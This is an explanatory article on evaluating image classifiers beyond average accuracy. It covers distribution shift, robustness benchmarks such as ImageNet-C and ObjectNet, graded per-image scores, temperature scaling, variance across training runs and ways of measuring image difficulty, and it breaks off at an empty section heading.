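# Evaluating image classifiers under distribution shift beyond average accuracy

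## What does average accuracy measure, and what is distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". Current classifiers are neural networks, and a training procedure sets their internal numbers using a large collection of labelled pictures, called the training set. Researchers then test the classifier on other labelled pictures, called the test set, and usually report its average accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice matches the label.

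The standard test in the field uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its test images, called the validation set, number 50,000, with 50 in each class. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a record for classifiers built by freezing a trained network and fitting only a simple final layer on top of it. Such a classifier mislabels about 5,350 of the 50,000 images, and its accuracy would be the same whether those errors were spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of picture.

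### What the average estimates

A classifier reaches its label by way of probabilities. In the procedure that *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes, the network turns the image into a list of numbers, and the classifier holds a list of the same length for each of the 1,000 class names. Multiplying the image's list by a class's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that class a raw score z. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities:

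p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Many classifiers learn the class lists from labelled pictures instead of deriving them from the class names, but the last steps are the same. Average accuracy depends only on whether the top class was right for each picture.

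Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, treat the test images as a sample from an underlying distribution of labelled pictures, and accuracy on them as an estimate of accuracy on that whole distribution. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is small, since a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. More images from the same distribution would narrow the interval, but they would not make the distribution any more like the pictures the classifier is used on. ImageNet's distribution is unusual in that, for example, every class has the same share of the validation set, whereas class frequencies in real tasks are rarely uniform, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

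The dependence on the mixture becomes explicit once an evaluator splits the test set into groups, meaning images that share some trait:

average accuracy = w_1 × a_1 + w_2 × a_2 + …

Here each a is the classifier's accuracy within one group, and each w is that group's share of the images, which depends on how somebody assembled the data rather than on the classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) calculates average accuracy this way, using the group shares in the training data, and notes that the result shows little about differences between groups.

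### One classifier, two mixtures

Suppose a classifier labels 98% of easy images correctly and 20% of hard ones. If hard images make up 5% of the test set, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%. If they make up half, its average accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 20% = 59%, even though the classifier has not changed. Each extra percentage point of hard images lowers average accuracy by 0.78 percentage points, because the accuracies on easy and hard images differ by 78 points.

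The fall from 94.1% to 59% reflects both how common hard images are and how badly the classifier does on them. The share of hard images depends on where people use the classifier, which its builders may not control. Accuracy on hard images is a property of the classifier, but an average over a test set with 5% hard images measures it poorly. If the classifier got every hard image wrong, its average would drop only to 93.1%. A rival that labels 97% of the easy images and 39% of the hard ones correctly would also average 94.1% on the first test set, but it would average 68% on the second, nine points better than the first classifier. Hard images already cause about two thirds of the first classifier's errors at the 5% mixture (4.0 points out of 5.9), so anyone who scored the two groups separately would notice the problem.

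In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to identify the type of building or land use in satellite photographs, using far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Its accuracy was 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. The same classifier would average 53% on a test set with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and 44% on a test set split evenly between the two.

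### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data people test or use it on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference can be slight or drastic, and it can take several forms.

Distribution shift can change how the images themselves look. Hospitals stain and scan tissue slides differently, for example. In one WILDS data set, the task is to detect whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital not used in training. Training and test sets are both balanced between tumour and normal tissue, so the label frequencies stay the same while the slides look different. Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on unseen images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images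 from the test hospital, though both figures varied by several percentage points between training runs.

Another kind of shift, subpopulation shift, is a change in the proportions of groups, which can occur while the distribution within each group stays fixed (*ProME*, 2026). *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the example of CelebA, a set of face photographs that classifiers sort into blond and not blond. The set contains very few blond men, so classifiers typically learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that helps on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. Backgrounds also produce spurious correlations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* that people tend to photograph sea turtles in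 the sea and tortoises on land, so water is a good clue for telling them apart, but it fails for a sea turtle on a beach. A classifier that relies on these correlations loses accuracy wherever blond men or sea turtles on beaches are common.

Label frequencies can change too. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5%. Infected and healthy lungs each look the same on an X-ray as they did in August, but many more lungs are infected. The distribution of images given the label, p(x|y), is constant while p(y) changes. Under the more familiar assumption of covariate shift, the frequency of images changes while p(y|x), the probability of a label given the image, is constant. A change in label frequencies can change average accuracy even when the detector stays the same. A useless detector that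 called every patient healthy would score 99.9% at the August rate and 95% if 5% of patients were really ill. A faint shadow is also more likely to mean pneumonia during an outbreak, and a detector trained on August's rates will tend to underestimate that probability.

When only group shares or label frequencies change, the accuracy within each group or class stays the same, and the evaluator can calculate the new average from the old accuracies and the new shares, as in the easy-and-hard example. When the appearance of the images changes, the accuracy within each group can change too, and the evaluator needs new labelled images to measure by how much. Many real shifts combine both kinds of change. The satellite classifier was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, and its makers also wanted it to do well in every region, regardless of how many images each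 region had supplied.

A lower score on OOD images doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the drop, because the new images may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding the heads of wheat plants in field photographs. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and dense wheat would be difficult even for a model trained only on it. Where they had enough data, they controlled for difficulty by adding some images from the test distribution to the training set, then scoring the model on the test distribution as before. For the satellite photographs, this gave 48.6% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training, so a good part of the loss there comes from the shift. The comparison between hospitals has no such control.

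### What the standard test sets change

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which use existing images that researchers have altered. Most of the commonly used test sets contain natural shifts.

To replicate ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources. They looked for photos uploaded in a similar period and gave paid online workers the original instructions for selecting images that show a given class. The set has 10,000 images, ten per class, and comes in three versions drawn from one pool of candidates. The versions differ in how often workers selected the images. In the version closest to the original, an image was selected by 73% of the workers who saw it, on average, and accuracy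 averaged over many classifiers was 11.8 points below ImageNet. In the version made of the most popular images, the average selection rate was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points above ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had reviewed all three versions by hand to remove wrong labels. Changing how they chose among correctly labeled images therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the whole range of the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a few small networks tuned to match it. This is the easy-and-hard example with real photographs. The size of the drop on the closest version is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correction for biases in how the replication was made.

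ImageNet-C is the main synthetic set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include camera noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. The objects and labels stay the same.

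ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with renditions. Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such renditions for ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images from 200 of the 1,000 classes, including cartoons, embroideries, origami figures, tattoos and toys. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, limited the results to black-and-white images, and removed the wrong ones by hand. The dataset has 50 images per class, but some classes had too few sketches, so they added flipped and rotated copies.

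*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) controls pose and background. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home. A phone display told them which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from, all chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It includes scenes that seldom appear on Flickr, such as chairs lying on their backs. In some respects the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually in the middle and little blocks the view.

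WILDS collects shifts that arise when people deploy models. Some of its ten data sets contain text, molecules or program code. The image sets include the tissue slides, the satellite photographs and 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the field. The classifier must name the animal in pictures from cameras absent from its training set, where the light, vegetation and local wildlife differ.

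Researchers still use these sets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026) tests on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of images that an earlier network misclassified. Some sets cover only part of ImageNet's classes, so Taori and colleagues compute the ID baseline only on ImageNet images from the same classes. This choice can change the baseline a lot. ResNet-50, a widely used older network, mislabels 23.9% of the full validation set in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues found an error of 7.9% on ImageNet images from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

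### Why an average over a shifted set has the same weakness

A score on any of these sets is again a weighted sum over groups, with weights that the set's builders chose. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as expected accuracy when each type of damage occurs about as often as it does in the world. Their summary score, however, counts all 15 types equally, because nobody has a single list of real frequencies that would suit every user. Each error is expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. ResNet-50 averages 76.7, but its score is 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. The brightness score would be far more useful than the average to someone installing an outdoor camera.

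Accuracy varies even more within ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues report 29% accuracy for ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, on the classes shared with ImageNet. It recognised 60 to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. Within a class, the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for backgrounds, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. A different mix of objects and poses from the same homes could therefore have produced a very different overall accuracy.

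Averaging over several test sets only adds another layer of weights. *TuringViT* (2026) measures robustness mainly by the plain mean of six scores, from ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Its gains are clearest on the first three, and its 24-layer model trails SigLIP2-L on the other three. Which model is better for a user depends on whether their pictures look more like Flickr photographs or more like drawings and oddly placed household objects, but the mean weights all six test sets equally.

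For several of the WILDS data sets, Koh and colleagues use measures other than a plain average. They judge the satellite classifier by the region where it performs worst. For the camera traps, they use a score that weights every species equally, however rarely it appears, because ecologists most need to count rare and endangered animals correctly.

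## How is a classifier scored on a single image?

Overall accuracy and worst-region accuracy are both calculated from the zero-one loss on each image. This loss is 0 if the class with the highest probability is the labelled class, and 1 otherwise, so its mean over a test set is the error rate. It doesn't measure how wrong a classifier was, so evaluators also use graded scores, which depend on the probabilities or on the raw scores from which they are computed.

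### Graded scores for one prediction

Let y be the labelled class and p(y) the probability that the classifier gives it. This true-class probability is already a usable score, and higher is better. Cross-entropy loss is its negative natural logarithm:

cross-entropy loss = −log p(y)

The loss is 0 when p(y) is 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches 0. Neural networks usually learn by minimising this loss over the training set.

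The margin is the raw score of the labelled class minus the highest raw score among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The Brier score compares all the probabilities with the ideal answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other:

Brier score = [1 − p(y)]² + the sum of p(k)² over the other classes

This version runs from 0 to 2. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) also divides by the number of classes, which makes the score 1,000 times smaller on ImageNet.

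Here are the scores for three predictions:

| Prediction | Zero-one loss | Cross-entropy loss | Margin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: label 0.49, one rival 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| B: label 0.001, one rival 0.999 | 1 | 6.91 | −6.91 | 2.00 |
| C: label 0.30, ten rivals 0.07 each | 0 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Zero-one loss is the same for A, a near miss, and B, a confident error. C is correct, yet its cross-entropy loss is higher than A's, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the labelled class, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the prediction must be right if the loss is below 0.69, because p(y) is then over one half, and wrong if the loss is above 6.91, because p(y) is then under 1 in 1,000. Between these values, the prediction could be right or wrong.

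A classifier that gave all 1,000 classes equal probability would also have a cross-entropy loss of 6.91, the same as B. Its Brier score would be 1.00, half of B's, and its margin would be 0. The margin ignores every class except the label and the highest-scoring other class. A margin of 4 can therefore go with a cross-entropy loss of 0.02 if only one other class has a non-negligible probability, or 2.96 if all 999 other classes are tied.

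Cross-entropy and the true-class probability, p(y), contain the same information about one image, but they behave differently when averaged over many images. If p(y) for one image falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its cross-entropy rises by 2.30, as much as if p(y) had fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. The fall from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changes the average true-class probability.

### Hard images and confident errors

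Graded scores are most useful on a hard subset, a part of a test set chosen because people or models find its images difficult. ImageNet-A is an extreme case for ResNet-50, because the set's builders selected photographs that this network misclassified. ResNet-50's zero-one loss is therefore 1 on every image, and accuracy can't distinguish the images it nearly got right from those it got badly wrong. Accuracy can also miss partial progress. If retraining raised the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.4 on every image, the mean cross-entropy loss would fall from 6.91 to 0.92, while accuracy could stay at zero. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) chose the margin over a right-or-wrong score partly because the latter discards the model's confidence.

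Images on which a classifier has a high loss can be hard for people too. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) shows the two images with the lowest loss and the two with the highest for a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The high-loss pair is harder for people to recognise, though four images are only an illustration.

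With an unbounded loss, one image can dominate the average. Suppose a classifier gives the label a probability of 0.9 on 99 images and one in a million on the hundredth. The last image's loss is 13.8, which is 57% of the total. If its probability fell to one in a trillion, its share would rise to 73%. The same image would contribute about half of the total Brier score (assuming the remaining probability always goes to a single other class), but its share could go no higher, because the Brier score has a maximum of 2. Images with extreme losses are worth checking by eye, since a wrong label can make a good answer count as a confident error. Extreme losses also strongly affect tail loss, the mean of the largest losses in a test set.

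### The scale of the scores

With two classes, cross-entropy loss depends only on the margin m:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Dividing both raw scores by 2 lowers the loss when the classifier is wrong and raises it when the classifier is right, but the prediction stays the same because the higher score is still higher. If the margin is 4 against the label (m = −4), the division halves the margin and cuts the loss from 4.02 to 2.13. If the margin is 4 in favor of the label, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13.

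Researchers call the divisor the temperature, T. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. No positive temperature changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Giraudon and colleagues' analysis of a two-class linear classifier helps explain why the scale is arbitrary. An image's distance from the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, equals its margin divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector. Doubling all the classifier's parameters doubles every margin and changes every loss, but doesn't move the boundary.

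Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore have very different losses. On a hard subset where most predictions are wrong, the one with smaller scores tends to have the lower loss. The temperature can also change which image counts as harder. In the table, prediction C has a higher loss than prediction A at T = 1, but at T = 0.5, C's loss falls to 0.43 and A's rises to 0.73.

### Fitting the temperature before comparing models

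The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which researchers commonly trace to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The evaluator finds the single temperature T that minimizes mean cross-entropy loss on labelled images the classifier did not train on, then divides all the classifier's scores by T.

A two-class classifier whose margin is always 4 in either direction, and which is wrong on 10% of ID images, has a mean loss of 0.418 at temperature T = 1 and 0.327 at T = 2. The minimum, 0.325, comes at T = 1.82, where the classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 90%, matching its accuracy. Fitting T also removes differences in the scale of the scores. A second classifier with the same predictions and scores twice as large would reach its minimum at T = 3.64, and dividing each classifier's scores by its own fitted T would give identical probabilities. *Rethinking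 Early Stopping* (2025) uses the loss that remains after temperature scaling as an estimate of the error that recalibration can't remove.

Ashukha and colleagues conclude that log-likelihoods (cross-entropy losses with the sign reversed) are comparable only at each model's best temperature. For example, they tested ensembles, which average the probabilities of several independently trained networks. Adding test-time augmentation, which also averages over altered copies of each image, seemed to make the ensembles worse on ImageNet at the default temperature, but made them better after temperature scaling. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same images, they split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on each half to score the other, and averaged the results over five random splits.

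Ashukha and colleagues studied only ID data. Fitting the temperature on ID data still makes sense for comparisons on hard or shifted images, because fitting it on those images can hide differences between classifiers. If the two-class classifier above were wrong on more than half of a hard subset, the best temperature for that subset would be infinite, giving both classes 50% on every image. Any other classifier of this kind would then have the same loss of 0.69. People who deploy a classifier also seldom have labels for the shifted data in advance. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) likewise requires an in-domain validation set for the fit.

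Skipping the fit can bias a comparison between older and newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some older networks, including ResNet-50, were overconfident on ImageNet, while the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident. Underconfidence lowers the loss on wrong predictions, so the raw losses would make the newer networks look too good on a hard subset.

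### What the fit cannot repair

Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong prediction, and it applies the same T to every image. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that a temperature chosen to reduce overconfidence makes correct predictions more underconfident and may still leave incorrect ones overconfident.

A temperature that suits ID data may also be wrong after a shift. Suppose the two-class classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 40% while its margins stay the same size. At T = 1.82 it still gives its chosen class 90%, though it is now right only 60% of the time. Its mean loss is 0.98, and a temperature of about 9.9 would lower it to 0.67. The temperature fitted on ID data still helped, since the loss at T = 1 would have been 1.62.

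A temperature fitted on in-distribution data can also make calibration worse under shift. Hekler and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the two most severe levels of ImageNet-C, such a temperature raised EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. EVA was underconfident before the fit, so the fit raised its confidence where its accuracy was falling. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clean satellite images barely changed calibration on cloudy ones. The mean calibration error of models pretrained on satellite data was 0.400 before the fit and 0.403 after it.

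A difference in ID-fitted loss on shifted images can still come partly from confidence that no longer matches accuracy, so it seems sensible to also report accuracy and a bounded score.

Cross-entropy can also favour models trained to minimise it. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* compares logistic regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on census records. Logistic regression had the lower cross-entropy loss, 0.36 against 0.48. The forest did better on Gini impurity, the measure its training minimises. The two models scored almost the same, 0.88 and 0.89, on a measure of how well they ranked people, which neither was trained on.

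### Zero-shot and trained classifiers

A zero-shot classifier uses the names of the classes, without training on labelled images for the task. Its raw scores are typically cosine similarities between image and text, which lie between −1 and 1, a range far too narrow for the softmax function to separate 1,000 classes. If the labelled class has a similarity of 0.3 and all the others have 0.1, the classifier ranks the correct class first by a clear margin, but the label's probability is only 0.0012 and the loss is 6.71. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of T = 0.01 before applying softmax reduces the loss to practically zero.

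*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes these near-uniform probabilities and states that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer under shift. Its alternative, which needs no labels from the new data, is to choose the temperature that brings the zero-shot model's probabilities on the test images closest to those of an ordinary trained classifier. This is useful for estimating accuracy but would be awkward for comparing the two models, because the trained classifier's confidence would set the scale of the zero-shot model's confidence.

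Both models must also choose from the same label set. An evaluator testing on ImageNet-R might give a zero-shot model only the 200 class names in that set, while a trained ImageNet classifier still spreads its probability over 1,000. Even if both models guessed uniformly, the zero-shot model would then have the lower loss, 5.30 against 6.91. Removing a wrong class can only raise the label's probability, and it sometimes changes the prediction. For example, if the label scores 5, a wrong class inside the 200 scores 3, a wrong class outside them scores 6, and all other classes are negligible, the full classifier predicts the class outside the 200 and has a loss of 1.35. Removing that class makes the prediction correct and lowers the loss to 0.13. The evaluator can make the comparison fair by dropping the other 800 scores before applying softmax and fitting both temperatures on ID images from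 the same 200 classes.

### The same image in different training runs

A score for one image also depends on chance. Training uses random numbers to set a network's starting weights, order the images and often alter them slightly, so a second run with the same settings produces a different network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. But 36.2% of the networks got one test image right and 60.7% got another right, so a single network's zero-one loss on images like these is largely a matter of chance.

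The average is steady because the errors are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, 21.97% of the networks would have got both of those images right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Errors on different images therefore mostly cancel out over a large test set. If a fraction e_i of runs gets image i wrong, independence implies that accuracy on n images has this standard deviation between runs:

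standard deviation = (1/n) × √[e_1(1 − e_1) + e_2(1 − e_2) + … + e_n(1 − e_n)]

For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points across runs, and Jordan observed 0.149. For a hard subset of 100 images, each misclassified in half the runs, it predicts 5 points. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 7 points on such a subset, and a reader might mistake that for a real improvement.

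On shifted data, some of the variation in accuracy reflects real differences between networks. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of images from each source. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ImageNet and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, and Jordan doesn't know why they differ.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in pools of 100. Accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points, but on up to about half of the test images, at least two of the networks with near-best accuracy gave different labels. This measure is strict, because one differing network among 100 is enough to count as disagreement. If each network independently had a 1% chance of departing from the usual label on an image,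 there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The disagreement still matters to anyone who relies on one network. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predicted diagnoses depended on the random seed.

Averaging an image's score over several runs makes it more stable. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) defines accuracy on a single image as the probability that a newly trained network gets it right. The paper uses this probability to build accuracy profiles, curves that show how accuracy on one image changes as average accuracy rises. Estimating the probability takes many runs. For an image that half of all networks get right, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 with 100. Ten runs would not reliably tell Jordan's two images apart.

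With cross-entropy, the order of averaging matters too. If one run assigns the label a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.001, their mean loss is 3.51. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.45, and a loss of 0.80. The lower figure is the loss of an ensemble of the two networks, so it would be a misleading estimate for someone who plans to train and use just one.

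## How are difficult images identified?

To compare classifiers on hard images, an evaluator must first decide which images are hard. One approach is to measure how long people need to recognise each image. Another looks for signs of difficulty in the behaviour of trained networks, and a third keeps the images that a chosen classifier gets wrong. These methods select different images, and the choice of method can affect which classifier looks best.

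### Viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), define an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which most people can name the object. They took 2,500 images from ImageNet's validation set and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 kinds of household object, and cropped each image around the object. Online workers saw an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern immediately replaced the image to disrupt further visual processing, and the worker then chose among the 50 object names with no time limit. After discarding 229 images, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images, or seven answers per image at each exposure.

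An image counts as recognised at an exposure if more than half of the seven answers are right (guesses would be right 2% of the time). Seven answers give only a rough measurement. If 60% of people could recognise an image at 100 milliseconds, there would be a 29% chance that fewer than four of the seven workers did. Mayo and colleagues use a finer score to describe whole datasets, the number of wrong answers out of all 42.

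By that measure, both datasets consist mostly of easy images. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of performance on current benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people. The two datasets also have very similar distributions of difficulty, even though ObjectNet's makers deliberately varied pose and background. A preliminary run on 340 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, showed the same skew toward easy images.

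Some of the skew may come from how the experimenters chose their images. They kept ObjectNet images in which the object was centred and clear after cropping, and discarded others, including some that were unrecognisable. Cropping also removes clutter, so viewing time measures how hard an object is to recognise once somebody has found it.

The harder images tend to show atypical objects, awkward lighting or partly hidden objects. But Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing time and the human annotations in ImageNet-X, which cover 16 traits such as pose and lighting. It therefore isn't clear exactly what makes an image slow to recognise.

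They repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the images and a fast monitor. At 17 milliseconds, accuracy was half that of the online workers, probably because slow home monitors display an image for longer than intended. With 10 seconds, the laboratory participants were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 points better than the online workers, and they did almost as well on the hardest images. The result for the hardest images is based on little data, since only three people saw each image at each exposure time and few of the 200 images can have been very hard. The hardest group also contains only images that most online workers recognised in 10 seconds, so human accuracy on it could not have been very low.

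Classifiers lose much more accuracy than people do. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, on images that people recognise when shown them for 17 milliseconds and on images that people recognise when shown them for 10 seconds but not for 250 milliseconds. ResNet-18 is a much smaller version of ResNet-152. CLIP is a family of OpenAI models that learned to match internet images with their captions, and its ViT-L/14 model is larger than its ViT-B/32 model.

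| Classifier | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 49.0 | 76.1 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 30.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.6 | 48.6 | 88.9 | 33.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1 | 72.3 | 97.4 | 70.1 |

Mayo and colleagues conclude that most model families improve mainly on easy images as they grow, and that CLIP is the exception. They base this on the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy, which they use to measure robustness. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the gap shrinks from 18.3 to 8.3 points on easy images but grows from 28.4 to 42.0 on hard ones. From the smaller CLIP model to the larger, it shrinks on both, from 6.7 to 0.7 points on easy images and from 15.0 to 2.2 on hard ones.

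On hard ImageNet images, ResNet-152 is 23.7 points more accurate than ResNet-18, and the larger CLIP model beats the smaller one by the same amount. On hard ObjectNet images, the gain is 10.1 points for the ResNets and 36.5 for CLIP. The larger ResNet therefore improved on hard images from both datasets, but its gain was much smaller on ObjectNet.

CLIP's advantage may also come partly from the experimental set-up. Mayo and colleagues fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes, which probably helped them more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the contrast between CLIP and the rest may not hold for newer models.

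### A human scale for distorted images

Researchers who distort photographs also need a way to compare distortions, because the strength of a blur and the strength of a contrast reduction have no common unit. For their ImageNet-C summary score, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each distortion by AlexNet's, which ties the scale to one network from 2012.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, base the scale on people's accuracy. They used existing data in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, with four people for each of 65 conditions (one type of distortion at one strength). The score for a condition is:

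score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy a is log[a/(1 − a)]. If people average 95% on undistorted images and 75% on distorted ones, the logits are 2.94 and 1.10. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of −3.7. A more negative score means a harder condition. On this scale, one setting of blurring, one that removes coarse structure and one that warps the picture are about equally hard, although they look very different.

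Xu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divided the conditions into four levels of difficulty. At the most extreme level, people did no better than chance, so Xu and colleagues left those conditions out when they ranked models by how closely their errors matched people's. Under moderate distortion, the errors of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, resembled people's more than those of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Under severe distortion, the order reversed, which an average over all distortion strengths would have hidden. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, ranked high at both levels, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

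Each condition's score is uncertain because it comes from only four people. The score also covers the whole condition, so it can't be used to identify the hard images within it. It measures how much a distortion hurts people's performance and doesn't depend on any model's training data, although Xu and colleagues call it an "OOD score".

### Signals from trained models

Experiments with people are expensive and slow, so researchers often estimate difficulty from models. The simplest measure is how many models misclassify an image. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 deliberately different classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, including CLIP, a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network and one that relies on small patches of the image. They call an image "trivial" if at least ten of the 11 models classified it correctly, and "impossible"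 if at least ten got it wrong. Trivial images made up 46.0% of the set and impossible ones 11.5%, so only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much difference between the models.

They also trained 13 networks, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The networks averaged 69% accuracy, but all 13 were right on the same 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on another 14.3%. If the images had been equally difficult and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

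Meding and colleagues measured agreement between models with a statistic called error consistency, which is 0 if two models share errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. Error consistency was around 0.7 for most pairs of networks on the full validation set, but it fell close to 0 for many pairs after the trivial and impossible images were removed. Meding and colleagues conclude that these images had masked differences between models.

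Part of that fall in agreement is probably due to how the images were selected. Removing images on which all the models agree tends to lower agreement on the rest, and with only two models it would leave only images on which they disagree. The result is still useful to evaluators because more than half of ImageNet's validation images barely distinguish these classifiers, so a small difference in average accuracy can correspond to a larger one on the images where they differ.

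Whether an image counts as "impossible" depends on the models tested. Meding and colleagues note that the share of images in each group changes with more accurate networks, and the networks they tested date from 2021 or earlier. They attribute only a small part of the impossible group to wrong labels.

People can often tell which images are difficult for a network. In a further experiment, participants saw one trivial and one impossible image side by side and judged which was easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual participants ranged from 72% to 89%. The pairs came from the two extremes, so the result provides little evidence about whether people and models would rank the images in between the same way.

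### When and where a network settles on an answer

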